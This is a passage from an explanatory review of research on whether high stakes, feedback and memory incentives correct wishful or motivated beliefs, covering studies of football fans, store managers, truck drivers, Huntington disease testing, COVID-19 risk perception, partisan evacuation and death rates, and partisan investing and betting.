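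In another task, participants chose which of four cards to turn over to check whether a rule holds. The researchers presented both this task and the probability problems in an abstract form and a more intuitive one. They also used two short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people say 10.

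| Task | Correct with $1.30 prize | Change with $130 prize | Largest gain that fits the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting answer | 38% | +10 points | 18 points |
| Probability problems, abstract | 11% | −3 points | 4 points |
| Probability problems, intuitive | 25% | +8 points | 18 points |
| Card task, abstract | 19% | −5 points | 3 points |
| Card task, intuitive | 59% | +3 points | 14 points |

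Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. In another task, an irrelevant number influenced students' estimates as much with the large prize as with the small one. Students took longer with the large prize, but an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. They were no more confident with the large prize, perhaps because they sensed that the extra effort had not helped much. The 68 researchers and students who gave the team predictions had expected the large prize to improve performance by about a quarter.

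The experiment limits what we can expect from effort, but it does not test motivated belief, because nobody in the study had a reason to hope that the ball cost 10 shillings. It does suggest when a very large reward might work. The wrong answers to the puzzles are easy to catch. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the total would be 120, so someone only has to doubt their first thought and do the sum. The abstract probability problem requires a method that many people don't know, so doubting their first answer isn't enough. A large prize might therefore correct a comforting belief that a person could easily check, such as one about their bank balance, but do little for a belief that takes expertise to judge, such as whether a lump is harmless.

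### A very large prize against a strong wish

None of these experiments offered a very large prize for accuracy to people who strongly wanted something to be true. The students in Nairobi could win a month's income, but they had no reason to hope for a particular answer. The football fans wanted their team to win, but they could earn at most 50 dollars for accuracy. Simmons and Massey acknowledge that optimism that survives a 50-dollar prize might disappear at 500, 5,000 or 50,000 dollars.

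Cost is one obstacle. If half of 385 fans won 5,000 dollars each, the researchers would pay almost a million dollars. They could spend less by working where incomes are lower, as Enke and colleagues did. For example, they could offer football fans or party supporters in Nairobi 130 dollars for correctly predicting a match or an election.

Hedging would be harder to deal with. A fan with a month's income at stake could predict a win for the rival team and be sure of either a victory or a windfall. A very large prize might then eliminate loyal predictions without changing fans' beliefs. To find out whether beliefs had changed, researchers would need a second measure that gave fans no such insurance, such as the advice they give a friend who has money on the game.

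## Studies of feedback and memory over time

Learning an outcome can correct someone's belief even if they aren't paid for accuracy, but they may accept an unwelcome result at first and return to the old belief a month later. Researchers therefore need to follow people for weeks or years to find out how long a correction lasts.

### An intelligence test and a month's wait

Zimmermann (2020), in *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, studied how people's beliefs about their own intelligence change after good and bad news. Participants took an intelligence test and then received true but incomplete news about their rank, so whether the news was good or bad depended on luck as well as ability.

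Suppose someone belongs to a group of ten, thinks every rank equally likely, and learns how they compare with three randomly chosen members. Without bias, they should draw these conclusions:

| Members they outscored, out of three | Chance of being in the top half of the group |
|---|---|
| 3 | 98% |
| 2 | 74% |
| 1 | 26% |
| 0 | 2% |

Someone who ranks fourth out of ten on the test will still score below at least two of three randomly chosen group members about 23 percent of the time. Because the feedback is noisy in this way, a researcher can compare people who did equally well on the test but received different feedback.

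Zimmermann gave people news about their performance and asked for their beliefs about it either straight away or a month later. Bad news lowered their opinion of their performance at first, but most of that effect had faded after a month, whereas the effect of good news lasted.

An experiment that ends the same afternoon could miss a bias that takes time to develop. Barron's participants weighted good and bad news about equally, but they gave their answers soon after seeing the information. They may have been unbiased, or they may have answered before the bias developed.

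Zimmermann also asked people to recall their feedback. Those who had received bad news recalled it less accurately than others recalled good news, and they more often said that they did not remember. Saying this instead of guessing meant giving up a chance to earn money. Perhaps a few of them remembered but disliked repeating a poor result.

### Two ways of paying for a better memory

Zimmermann then tested whether incentives could help people retain or recall the bad news. In one experiment, he announced that he would ask people for their beliefs again. A month later, their beliefs reflected the bad news more strongly than without the announcement, by about 12 percentage points.

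This is some of the better evidence that consequences can restrain motivated belief, because people remembered an unwelcome fact when they knew they would need it. But announcing that information will be needed could also help people remember ordinary facts, because it gives them a reason to rehearse the information or write it down. The effect could therefore occur even if people would otherwise have simply forgotten the bad news, without any motive to avoid it.

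In the other experiment, Zimmermann unexpectedly offered people 50 euros, a month after they received the news, for recalling it correctly, and their recall improved. The offer could not have restored lost memories, so at least some people must still have had the information and failed to use it when less was at stake.

Zimmermann's result suggests that people had suppressed the memory. A milder explanation is that they had not tried very hard to recall it, as happens with any half-forgotten name or date. More guessing could also explain some of the improvement. If there were four possible messages and a fifth of participants switched from "I don't remember" to a blind guess, the share of correct answers would rise by five percentage points without anyone remembering more.

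Zimmermann's late reward worked, which seems to conflict with Kunda's finding that late warnings to be accurate did not help. Both findings could hold if a late incentive can make people recall what they stored but cannot supply details they never noticed. A late incentive would then help someone recall a simple, memorable fact such as a test result, but do little for someone who skimmed an unwelcome article.

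The announcement is the more useful of the two incentives outside the laboratory, though few people get one. A student who does badly in a practice exam knows that the real exam is coming, but most people who learn that they are worse than average at managing money or judging character have no set date when they will need to remember it.

### Whether good news is simply easier to remember

People might remember good news better even if they had no wish to protect their self-esteem. Psychologists have found that memories are easier to recall when they match a person's current mood, a pattern called mood congruence. Most people feel fairly cheerful most of the time, so mood congruence alone would make pleasant memories easier to recall.

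Prati and Saucet (2025), in *Is motivated memory (just) a matter of mood?*, tested whether mood congruence explains why people recall positive feedback better than negative feedback. In a laboratory experiment, they used a video clip to put some people in a bad mood. In a nationally representative survey, they looked at people whose usual mood was low compared with the rest of the population. Both groups still recalled positive feedback better. If mood congruence were the whole explanation, they should have recalled negative feedback at least as well.

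Even if mood is ruled out, people who have forgotten a result may infer it from their general opinion of themselves. Someone who considers themselves clever will assume that they did well on an intelligence test, and so "remember" good news. In that case, optimism causes the flattering memory rather than resulting from it. Recall improved when Zimmermann offered a surprise reward of 50 euros, which is evidence that this is not the complete explanation, because people with no trace of the original news could have improved only by guessing more often.

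People can also remember bad news but misremember how informative it was. In *The motivated memory of noise*, Hagenbach, Jacquemet and Sternal (2025) gave people an imperfect message about their relative intelligence and showed it to them again at a second stage, so that nobody could forget it. The researchers reminded only some people how informative the message was. Among people who received bad messages, those who weren't reminded rated the messages as significantly less informative than those who were.

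A small error in remembering how reliable a message was can undo much of its correction. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent belief that they are in the top half, and a message that is right 75 percent of the time tells them they are in the bottom half. Their belief should fall to 25 percent. If they later recall the message as right only 60 percent of the time, their belief rises back to 40 percent, even though they remember what it said.

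These results make it more likely that people are motivated to forget, but each experiment assumes that participants care about their score and that they protect themselves from bad news by forgetting it. The review *Motivated Memory in Economics* points out that studies in this field always test both assumptions together. If an experiment finds no bias in recall, participants may not have cared about their score, or they may have cared but dealt with the news in another way, such as doubting the test.

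### A season of football forecasts

Memory should matter less when new results arrive every week. In *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) followed fans of American professional football through the 17 weeks of the 2008 season. Each week the fans predicted the winner and the winning margin of the coming games. The main analysis covers the 386 fans who completed at least 14 of the weekly surveys. They resembled those who dropped out on nearly every measure.

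Fans picked their favorite team to win 69 percent of the time, although these teams won exactly half their games. They picked other teams about half the time. The bias declined a little early in the season, then grew again, and was as strong after four months as after four weeks.

The fans' predictions about their own team became more closely correlated with the results as the season went on, while their predictions about other teams did not improve. They got better at telling which games their team was likely to win but still expected too many wins overall.

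The researchers also found good evidence that wanting a team to win made fans more optimistic. Fans were 19 percentage points more likely to pick a team if it was their favorite, and still 16 points more likely after the researchers allowed for the quality of the teams and how much fans knew about them. Fans who rated how badly they wanted a win each week were more optimistic in the weeks when they wanted it more. Fans picked their own team about half the time when bookmakers gave it a 30 percent chance of winning, although a fan who agreed with those odds would never have picked it.

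The payments gave fans very little reason to resist this bias. Fans could earn up to $3.50 a week, minus 25 cents for each point of average error in their predicted margins. There were about 14 games a week, and a fan's own team played in only one. Adding five points to that team's predicted margin would therefore cost the fan at most 9 cents. The best forecaster each week won a $50 gift card, but a single game would seldom decide who won it.

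The season therefore tested feedback with almost no accuracy incentive. Some fans may have picked their team out of loyalty without believing it would win, and the same may be true of the later experiment with 50-dollar prizes. Massey and colleagues think loyalty is an unlikely explanation because the bias varied from week to week and was largest for close games. But a loyal fan might also want to show more support before an important game, and might be embarrassed to predict a win in a hopeless one.

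Results that seem clear can also be weak evidence. A team plays 16 games in a regular season, so a fan who picks it to win 11 and sees it win 8 has been too optimistic by only three games. The fan can blame each of those losses on an injury, a bad refereeing decision or something else. But most fans had presumably watched their team for several years, which gave them far more evidence than one season provides.

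### Managers who misremember their rank

Feedback at work is harder to dismiss because it affects people's pay. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022), in *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory*, studied 239 store managers at a chain selling food and drink. Every quarter the company ranks its managers on profits, sales growth, customer service and a senior manager's evaluation. It sends each manager the complete ranking, and they discuss it with a superior. The median bonus is about 22 percent of base salary for the quarter. Managers in the top fifth typically get 36 percent, and those in the bottom fifth get 13 percent.

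In late 2015 the researchers asked managers which fifth of the ranking they would reach that quarter and paid about $22 for a correct prediction. They also asked managers to recall their rank in the second quarter, which the managers had learned roughly two months earlier, and paid $1.50 for an answer within ten places of the actual rank. The managers could not consult each other or their phones, and the researchers promised not to show their answers to the company.

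A third of the managers predicted that they would finish in the top fifth. This alone does not prove that they were biased, because a manager with a 30 percent chance of finishing in the top fifth and a smaller chance of finishing in any other fifth should predict the top fifth, even though that prediction will probably be wrong. The researchers therefore used eight quarters of past results to calculate the most likely finish for each of the 77 managers with long enough records.

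| Comparison | Too favorable | Accurate | Too unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction against the actual result | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| Prediction against the forecast from past results | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Recalled rank against actual rank | 56% | 20% | 24% |

On average, managers recalled a rank more than 30 places better than their real one. Those who had finished near the top remembered their rank accurately, so it was not too obscure to recall. Errors were more common among lower-ranked managers and were mostly in their favor. The researchers found a similar bias after leaving out the bottom fifth, which they did because managers at the very bottom can hardly err in any other direction. Actual performance still limited what managers remembered, with a correlation of 0.71 between recalled and actual rank.

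Managers who remembered a better rank also predicted a better one. Among managers with the same actual result in the second quarter, those whose recalled performance was one standard deviation higher predicted finishing almost a tenth of the ranking higher. Their actual second-quarter result was less strongly related to their predictions, and that relationship could be due to chance. Managers with flattering memories also tended to make predictions that were too high for their record, although the estimates are imprecise because few managers had long records.

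The link does not establish that bad memory causes overconfidence, because a manager who has forgotten the figure and thinks highly of themselves might both guess a good past rank and predict a good future one. The news in Zimmermann's experiment was partly random, but these managers' ranks and memories were not randomly assigned. The two studies are more convincing together, since one shows unwelcome news fading over a month and the other finds the expected pattern in people's working lives.

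Students and investors make similar errors. Huffman and colleagues cite an experiment by Chew, Huang and Zhao in which students remembered doing better on a test of cognitive ability than they had. Fernbach and Walters (2021) report from three studies of about 900 investors that investors remember their past returns as better than they were, which makes them overconfident about future returns. The economist Conlon notes that biased expectations often accompany biased memories, including in research on self-control.

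Experience did not help the managers much. Those with less than two years at the company correctly predicted their fifth of the ranking 35.7 percent of the time, compared with 35.2 percent for those with more. Among managers with up to two years' experience, 83 percent misremembered their rank, compared with 78 percent of the rest.

The bonuses reward good results, not accurate expectations, so they do not make this a case of high stakes failing to correct a belief. Falling by one fifth in the ranking costs most managers about 4 percent of their base quarterly salary. Overestimating their future rank by the same amount costs them nothing unless it leads to worse decisions, and the overconfident managers performed no worse than the others. Some may even have worked harder because of their overconfidence, as in Bénabou and Tirole's account of confidence.

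The managers' stake in an accurate prediction was therefore mostly the $22 from the researchers, and their stake in an accurate memory was $1.50. Zimmermann's 50-euro result suggests that a larger reward might have helped some managers recall their true ranks. Their answers still show what they had in mind on an ordinary working day, when they have no large reward for remembering.

### Truck drivers who expect too many miles

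Long-distance truck drivers in the United States usually earn a fixed amount per mile, so every pay slip shows them how productive they have been. Hoffman and Burks (2020), in *Worker overconfidence*, followed 895 newly trained drivers at a large trucking company for up to two years. Each week the drivers received a message on the truck's computer asking how many paid miles they expected to drive in the next pay week. The company never saw their answers, so drivers could not impress a supervisor by exaggerating.

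At first the drivers overestimated their weekly mileage by about 500 miles, or a quarter of their average. After 100 weeks they still overestimated it by 150 to 200 miles. The pattern was similar among drivers who stayed for at least 75 weeks, so it was not simply a result of the most or least realistic drivers leaving.

The error shrank by more than half, though Hoffman and Burks emphasize how slowly this happened. Two years of weekly results seem to have corrected much of the drivers' optimism, while a season of games did not do the same for the football fans, nor did quarterly rankings for the managers. Some of the change may have come from drivers improving at the job and getting closer to their own expectations.

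Drivers can blame a bad week on weather, traffic or slow unloading. Mileage varied so much that drivers underestimated it in 35 percent of weeks. But this variation should average out within months. Even if one driver's weekly mileage varied as much as the whole workforce's, a 16-week average would usually be within about 200 miles of that driver's true average. The researchers estimated that drivers learned much more slowly than they would have by weighing the evidence correctly.

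Drivers could learn this slowly because they forget or ignore bad weeks, or because they sincerely believe that each week's mileage reveals little about the next, which requires no motive. They may also have answered a slightly different question, by giving the mileage they were aiming for or the mileage they would reach if nothing went wrong. Drivers answered only 28 percent of the weekly questions, although adjusting for differences between those who answered and those who didn't had little effect on the results.

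Hoffman and Burks ran an experiment at a second trucking company to check whether drivers meant their predictions. They randomly assigned 272 drivers to receive either no payment or up to 10 dollars a week for accurate predictions. After two to six weeks, some drivers moved to a reward of up to 50 dollars.

| Weekly reward for accuracy | Change in predicted miles that fits the data | Largest share of the bias it could have removed |
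|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 | From a fall of 131 to a rise of 66 | About half |
| Up to $50 | From a fall of 181 to a rise of 171 | About 70% |

Drivers in this sample overestimated by an average of 250 miles, so neither reward removed all the bias. The best estimates are that the smaller reward reduced the overestimate by about 30 miles and the larger one by about 5. However, the study could easily have missed a reduction of a third, which was the average in the partisan surveys.

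The drivers' expectations, unlike the managers' predictions, appear to affect an important decision: whether to quit. Among drivers with the same average mileage so far, those who expected 100 more miles a week were about 6 percent less likely to quit. Hoffman and Burks used a model of these decisions to estimate the effects of eliminating drivers' overconfidence. Drivers would be moderately better off because they would make better choices about when to leave. The company's profits would fall substantially because it would lose more of the people it had paid to train, so an employer in this position has little reason to correct its workers' beliefs.

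At the second company, the researchers also told some drivers that truckers tend to be overconfident about their mileage. The drivers lowered their predictions somewhat, but the effect seemed to fade with time, much as the effect of bad news did in Zimmermann's experiment. People can also easily apply a general warning to others rather than themselves, as Babcock and her colleagues found when they told negotiators about bias.

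Nobody told the drivers how far off their earlier predictions had been. Hoffman and Burks think such feedback might have made the overconfidence less persistent, and Massey and colleagues likewise allow that more explicit feedback might have reduced the fans' optimism. The fans could see their weekly earnings, but these combined the errors from all the games and did not show the errors for their own team separately. Drivers who have to remember their predictions can also misremember them. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing half the drivers their past predictions beside their actual mileage every week and leaving the other half to rely on memory.

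## Observation of people with their health or money at risk

Outside the laboratory, people can lose their savings or their lives because of a mistaken belief. These stakes are higher than any experimenter could offer, but their effect on belief is hard to isolate, because people with more reason to be accurate usually also care more about the outcome. If people who may have a fatal disease are optimistic, their extra dread may have outweighed their extra reason to be careful, or the danger may have made no difference to what they believed.

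Engelmann and colleagues point out another problem with field data. Usually nobody has randomly given some people a stronger reason to hope than others, so something other than wishing may explain their optimism. The most useful studies therefore use cases where one thing changed, such as the date of a return to work or the availability of a vaccine, while the rest stayed much the same.

### A test that few people take

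Huntington disease causes involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and death follows about 20 years later. There is no cure. The child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually becomes ill. Since 1993, people have been able to learn for certain from a blood test whether they have the mutation. The laboratory work costs 200 to 300 dollars, and the total is perhaps twice that with the medical visits and counseling that most centers require.

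Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, used data on 1,001 at-risk people in the United States and Canada who had not taken the test when they joined. Roughly every nine months, a clinician examined each participant and rated how likely they were to have the disease, but did not tell them the rating. Participants gave their own estimate from 0 to 100. Over ten years, about 7 percent took the test.

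People with few signs of the disease put their risk at about 40 percent on average, while the researchers calculated it at 50 percent. As the signs became clearer, the true risk rose to nearly 100 percent, but people's average estimate rose only to just over 50. Even among people whose signs left the clinician at least 99 percent confident, 11 percent said there was no chance they carried the mutation.

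Participants were not paid for these answers, but they also made major decisions as if they believed them. People who knew they carried the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew they did not, and more likely to make major financial changes. Untested people behaved almost exactly like those who knew they were free of the mutation. This was largely true even of untested people whose signs implied a risk above 90 percent, although they showed some tendency to retire earlier.

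Oster's team explains the pattern with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's model. Untested people can enjoy believing that they are healthy, but they then plan for a healthy life. A good test result changes nothing for someone who already believes this. A bad result allows better plans, which the model values at *Ω* (omega), but takes away comfort worth *δ* (delta). If *p* is the chance of carrying the mutation and *C* is the cost of the test, then taking it is worth

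*p*(*Ω* − *δ*) − *C*

Suppose *Ω* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.3, on a scale where a healthy, well-planned future is worth 1 and a well-planned future with the disease is worth 0. Before subtracting its cost, the test is worth 0.10 to someone with a 50 percent risk and 0.14 to someone with a 70 percent risk. If *δ* is larger than *Ω*, a person is better off refusing even a free test.

The formula explains why participants were more likely to take the test after their symptoms got worse, but only up to a certain level of risk. Above that level, people in the model plan for illness even without the test, so they have less to learn from it. If planning for illness when healthy is as harmful as planning for health when ill, that level is about 73 percent in the example, and at a risk of 90 percent the test is worth almost nothing. In the data, however, testing was most common among people with unmistakable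 signs, so the researchers had to extend the model to allow for people who take the test to confirm what they already know.

### Whether the disease itself hides the symptoms

The most extreme optimism in the Huntington data may have a medical cause. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013) point out in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* that the disease damages brain circuits that people need to recognize their own impairments. In studies they review, patients underestimated their own difficulties but judged other people's accurately. In another study, half of the mutation carriers who developed visible symptoms did not notice when the symptoms began. They already knew from testing that they carried the mutation, so they were not protecting a hope that they were free of it.

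Klinowski and Paulsen also note that the share of people reporting no risk was highest among those with the most visible signs. The comfort model predicts that this share never rises with the true risk, but it would rise if the disease impaired awareness as it advanced.

Oster and colleagues argue that confusion is an unlikely explanation, because people with mild signs also failed to raise their estimates and confusion should not consistently make people too hopeful. However, impaired awareness could explain both the failure to raise estimates and the excess hope, since some research finds it years before diagnosis. The safest evidence of wishful thinking is therefore the ten-point gap among people with few signs, many of whom did not have the mutation. Some of that gap may reflect accurate beliefs, because the 50 percent benchmark does not allow for age, and the risk falls as a person grows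 older without symptoms.

Impaired awareness does not explain why so few healthy people at risk take the test. Some may worry about insurance or privacy, and many who take it pay for it themselves, probably to keep the result private. But people often avoid unwelcome information about other diseases too. Oster and colleagues cite studies in which about 60 percent of people with a family history of breast or ovarian cancer took a genetic test, as did about 40 percent of those with a family history of colon cancer. Only 25 percent of people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease were interested in one.

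People seem more willing to learn a test result when they can act on it, as we would expect if a stake in accuracy matters. The comparison between cancer tests and the Huntington test is rough, because bad news from a cancer test is also less devastating than bad news from the Huntington test, which leaves no hope. People also agree to genetic tests more readily when the offer is hypothetical, so what they say in advance is a poor predictor of what they will do.

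### Returning to work in a pandemic

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers observe how beliefs change as a danger gets closer. Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, surveyed people who were working from home and would have to return to their workplaces on a date they had not chosen. Karoub (2022), in *Workers returning to the office soon become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety*, reports a sample of more than 3,800.

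People who were due back at work soon were more optimistic than people due back later, both about the risk of infection at work and about how ill an infection would make them. The difference was larger among people over 60 and people with medical conditions that made the virus more dangerous. Underestimating the risk could do these workers the most harm, but they presumably also had the most reason to dread it.

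Better information could explain part of this. People about to return may have heard more about their employer's precautions, and some employers may have reopened early because their workplaces were safer. But precautions at work would not make an infection milder or explain why people due back soon thought working from home was riskier than others did. Wishful thinking explains all of these results, since people who have to go back feel better if they believe that the office is safe and that home is not much safer.

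The researchers found no difference in this optimism by political views or willingness to take risks. They measured what people said they believed but did not measure whether the optimists took fewer precautions.

### A voucher for a café

In *Motivated Risk Assessments*, Islam (2021) created a temptation instead of relying on an existing one. In March 2021, while infections were rising in southern Sweden and cafés were still open, he randomly assigned students a local café voucher worth either 100 kronor (about 12 dollars) or 15 kronor. Both vouchers lasted two weeks, and 434 students completed surveys before and after.

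The larger voucher raised the share of students who used their voucher by 40 percentage points and the share who visited any café by 13 points. Over the two weeks, students with the smaller voucher came to see cafés as riskier, in line with the case numbers, while those with the larger voucher came to see them as safer. The difference in voucher size moved the two groups' ratings apart by 0.24 standard deviations.

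Students who used their voucher answered the questions again just before the visit, and their ratings had already fallen. That drop therefore didn't come from having a pleasant, uneventful visit, which could reasonably make someone less worried. They did not report following the news more closely. Those with the large voucher also tended to remember their original ratings as lower than they had been, which would have made it easier to feel consistent.

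Islam also asked students what share of new infections came from cafés and restaurants, and gave them a chance to win up to 500 kronor for a correct answer. The average estimate was initially about 20 percent, and fell by about 2 percentage points among students with the small voucher and about 5 among those with the large one. The effect therefore appeared in paid answers as well as unpaid ones, although the experiment could not show whether paying for accuracy had reduced it.

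Students mostly changed their minds about the danger they posed to other people. The large voucher lowered their rating of that risk by 0.28 standard deviations, but lowered their rating of the risk to themselves by only 0.10, a drop that could be due to chance. The effect was large among students who scored high on altruism and small among the rest. Engelmann's team concludes that the students wanted to feel they were not behaving badly, rather than to calm fears about their own health.

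That is probably right, though both estimates are imprecise and their margins of error overlap. Young adults also had little reason to fear for themselves, so a comforting belief had little fear to relieve. The experiment is good evidence that a wish can change a judgement about a real danger, but other people would have borne most of the harm from a mistake. In cost-benefit models, harm to others restrains a person's beliefs only as far as they care about it.

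Islam gave some students facts about the long-term effects of COVID-19 and the danger that young people's behavior posed to the old. This raised their ratings of the risk by about 0.2 standard deviations but did not noticeably weaken the effect of the voucher.

### Leaving before a hurricane

Supporters of both parties presumably hope that a hurricane will miss them, so if they respond differently to a warning, that hope cannot explain the difference. But the danger should at least discourage insincere responses, because someone who stays at home to make a political point could drown.

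Elisa Long's research team used smartphone locations to estimate who left home before Hurricane Irma reached Florida in 2017. They estimated that 45 percent of likely Clinton voters and 34 percent of likely Trump voters left, according to Scientific American. The UCLA Anderson Review reports that a gap of 10 or 11 percentage points remained between Democrats and Republicans who lived less than two football fields apart. Neighbors that close face nearly the same wind and water, and the researchers found that wealth and education did not explain the difference.

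The data record only what people did, and some may have stayed because they were more willing to take risks or wanted to protect their property, not because they expected a weaker storm. But a lasting party difference in these motives should show up in every storm, and the researchers found no party gap before Hurricane Harvey, less than a month earlier, or before Hurricane Matthew in 2016. Before Irma, the conservative commentators Rush Limbaugh and Ann Coulter publicly cast doubt on hurricane warnings. They had said much less about the other two storms. The comparison cannot prove that their comments kept people at home, since the storms also differed in other ways, but it makes trust in different sources a better explanation than a general difference in willingness to take risks.

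A person who trusts the wrong source can hold a false belief without wanting it to be true. But a wish may have influenced their earlier choice of source, as in Byrnes's example of someone who reads only stories about violent socialists.

A similar difference appeared in a YouGov poll as Hurricane Milton approached Florida in 2024. Mahoning Matters reports that 19 percent of Republicans and 8 percent of Democrats said they probably or definitely would not leave home if their local government ordered an evacuation. The respondents were from across the country and most had no storm coming, so their stated intentions could include some bravado. Nearly a quarter of Americans polled also said they could not afford to evacuate.

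Experience with hurricanes may affect evacuation more than party does. *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits*, from Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, compares evacuations before Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. People in coastal areas that hurricanes often hit were much more likely to leave than people inland. Coastal residents may have learned from earlier storms to take warnings seriously, as the learning theory predicts, but the researchers think several factors contributed.

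### Party and deaths from COVID-19

The pandemic lasted much longer than a hurricane, so people had time to notice the danger and change their minds. Research on whether they did often compares places. *The evolving roles of US political partisanship and social vulnerability* found that the virus first struck Democratic-leaning cities with many international connections, but that between October 2020 and February 2021, Republican-leaning counties with loose mask rules had death rates up to three times as high as those in Democratic-leaning counties. *The health costs of losing political representation* summarizes other studies, including one that tracked 15 million smartphones, in which Republican areas practiced less social distancing.

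Comparing death rates by county can mislead, because the people who die in a Republican county are not necessarily Republicans. In *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023) avoided this problem by linking 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to voter records from 2017. They used deaths in 2018 and 2019 to calculate how many deaths to expect without a pandemic, then measured how far actual deaths exceeded that number.

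| Period | Excess deaths, Republicans | Excess deaths, Democrats | Difference after adjusting for age and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| April to December 2021 | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The second period began when all adults in both states became eligible for a vaccine. During it, about 126 Republicans died for every 100 Republican deaths expected, compared with about 118 Democrats for every 100 Democratic deaths expected. The difference was greatest in counties with low vaccination rates and almost disappeared in those with the highest rates.

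The two parties' death rates diverged once people had an effective way to protect themselves and had to decide whether to use it. If danger closed partisan gaps, the rates should have converged as deaths mounted. The divergence fits the July 2020 survey in Peterson and Iyengar's *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, in which payment narrowed the partisan gap on COVID-19 questions by only about 10 percent.

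The death records do not include people's vaccination status or beliefs. Republicans and Democrats may also have differed in their health, income or insurance, and those differences may have mattered more when new variants spread. Most of the gap between the parties came from Ohio. Over the whole pandemic, Republicans had higher excess death rates among people aged 75 and over, but Democrats had higher rates among those aged 65 to 74. The oldest people faced the greatest danger, and it did not remove the gap among them, but no simple account of stakes explains why the gap reversed among people aged 65 to 74.

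A wider distrust of medicine may be part of the explanation. Elder and O'Brian (2026), in *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, followed a national sample of Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2022. Between 2020 and 2022, 0.2 percent of those who had called themselves very liberal died of disease. The rate was 1.14 percentage points higher among those who had called themselves very conservative, and COVID-19 did not account for all of the difference. In a separate survey, people on the right expressed less trust in their own doctors, less willingness to seek care for other illnesses, and more doubt that drugs for their chronic conditions worked.

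Elder and O'Brian present these results as descriptive. Some of the causation may run from health to politics. About half of the growth in an earlier health gap between liberals and conservatives came from people who switched sides, and those who became conservative were less healthy. But if distrust does keep people from treatment, few of them will see clear evidence that they were wrong. Someone who stops taking blood pressure pills usually feels no worse for years, and someone who refuses a vaccine and survives may conclude that it was unnecessary.

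### Managers who bought houses in a bubble

Financial mistakes are easier to measure, and many of the people who make them have expert knowledge. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong studied the personal home purchases of managers in mortgage securitization, the business of turning home loans into bonds. After the American housing market collapsed, many people suspected that such managers had seen the crash coming but kept selling bad loans to earn bonuses. If so, the managers should have been careful with their own money.

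The researchers compared about 400 of these managers with similar numbers of lawyers and of financial analysts who did not work on housing. Between 2004 and 2006, the securitization managers were no more likely than the others to sell their homes or hold off buying. They were more likely to buy a second home or move to a more expensive one, which suggests that few of them expected a crash. Their purchases also turned out worse than those of the other groups.

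These managers had far more at stake in a house than in any laboratory bonus, but they still missed the danger. Their purchases do not show why they missed it. Their income depended on the housing boom, which gave them a reason to want it to last, but they also spent their days among colleagues and data that made rising prices look normal. Good bonuses may also have made them feel rich enough to buy a second home. The study is therefore better evidence that their optimism was sincere than that it was wishful.

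### Investing and spending after an election

Elections abruptly change what partisans tell surveys they expect from the economy, so researchers can check whether partisans also change their investments. Meeuwis, Parker, Schoar and Simester (2022), in *Belief Disagreement and Portfolio Choice*, used the financial records of millions of American households and inferred each household's likely party from political donations in its neighborhood. After Donald Trump's victory in 2016, likely Republicans moved money into stocks and likely Democrats into safer assets.

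These investors backed their opinions with their savings, so cheering for a party is an unlikely explanation. Other concerns, such as new worries about their jobs, could have caused the change, but the researchers compared households in similar circumstances and concluded that the two sides had interpreted the same public news differently. This does not show that either side was wishful, because a Republican who sincerely thinks that lower taxes help companies would buy stocks after a Republican victory regardless of their hopes.

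Spending did not follow the same pattern. In *Partisan Bias, Economic Expectations, and Household Spending* (2023), Mian, Sufi and Khoshkhou found that partisans' reported expectations shifted sharply after the 2008 and 2016 elections, but administrative records showed no corresponding change in household spending. The simplest explanation is that many survey answers were exaggerated. In support of this view, Rholes and Wabitsch found that payment for accuracy removed most of the partisan gap in inflation forecasts, but they also cite several studies in which partisan feeling did affect spending.

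The investment and spending results can both be right. Moving retirement savings between funds takes a few minutes, and even a small difference in belief is a reason to do it. Buying a car depends mostly on income and need, so a household that has become slightly more hopeful about the country may not change its plans.

Professional forecasters have their reputations at stake as well as their pay. Kay and colleagues, cited by Rholes and Wabitsch, found a partisan gap in professionals' forecasts of economic growth but not of inflation. Expertise and a stake in accuracy apparently do not always remove the influence of party, although economists of different parties may also have learned different theories of economic growth.

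### Betting on one's own side

Bets are an imperfect test of belief because, although people lose money when they are wrong, many dislike betting against their own side whatever they expect. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick (2018), in *Betting Your Favorite to Win*, offered people bets against the sports teams and presidential candidates they supported. In two of the experiments, more than 45 percent of participants turned down a free 5-dollar bet against their own team, which could only have gained them money.

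Optimism cannot explain this refusal, because even a fan who is almost certain of victory loses nothing by accepting the bet. The researchers concluded that betting against the team felt disloyal. More people accepted such bets when the possible winnings were larger, so money can overcome this loyalty in some people. A bet on one's own candidate may therefore express loyalty, a belief or both. Loyalty shifts bets in the opposite direction from the hedging that complicated Mayraz's experiment, and a researcher who sees only the bets cannot easily separate either one from belief.

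Election markets let people trade contracts whose payout depends on an election result, so the prices work as rough forecasts. In a 1988 market at the University of Iowa, contracts paid out according to each candidate's share of the vote. *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (Forsythe, Nelson, Neumann and Wright, 1992) reports that traders tended to buy shares in the candidate they preferred and to think that this candidate had won the televised debates. The final prices nevertheless predicted the result very closely. The researchers attributed this accuracy to a small group of active traders who showed little of this bias and set prices by buying when the price looked too low and selling when it looked too high.

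### Correcting a price without correcting people

The Iowa market produced a good forecast even though most of its traders remained biased. In a simple model of how this can happen, bettors divide their money between "yes" and "no" contracts in proportion to how likely they think each result is. The market price then equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each bettor has.

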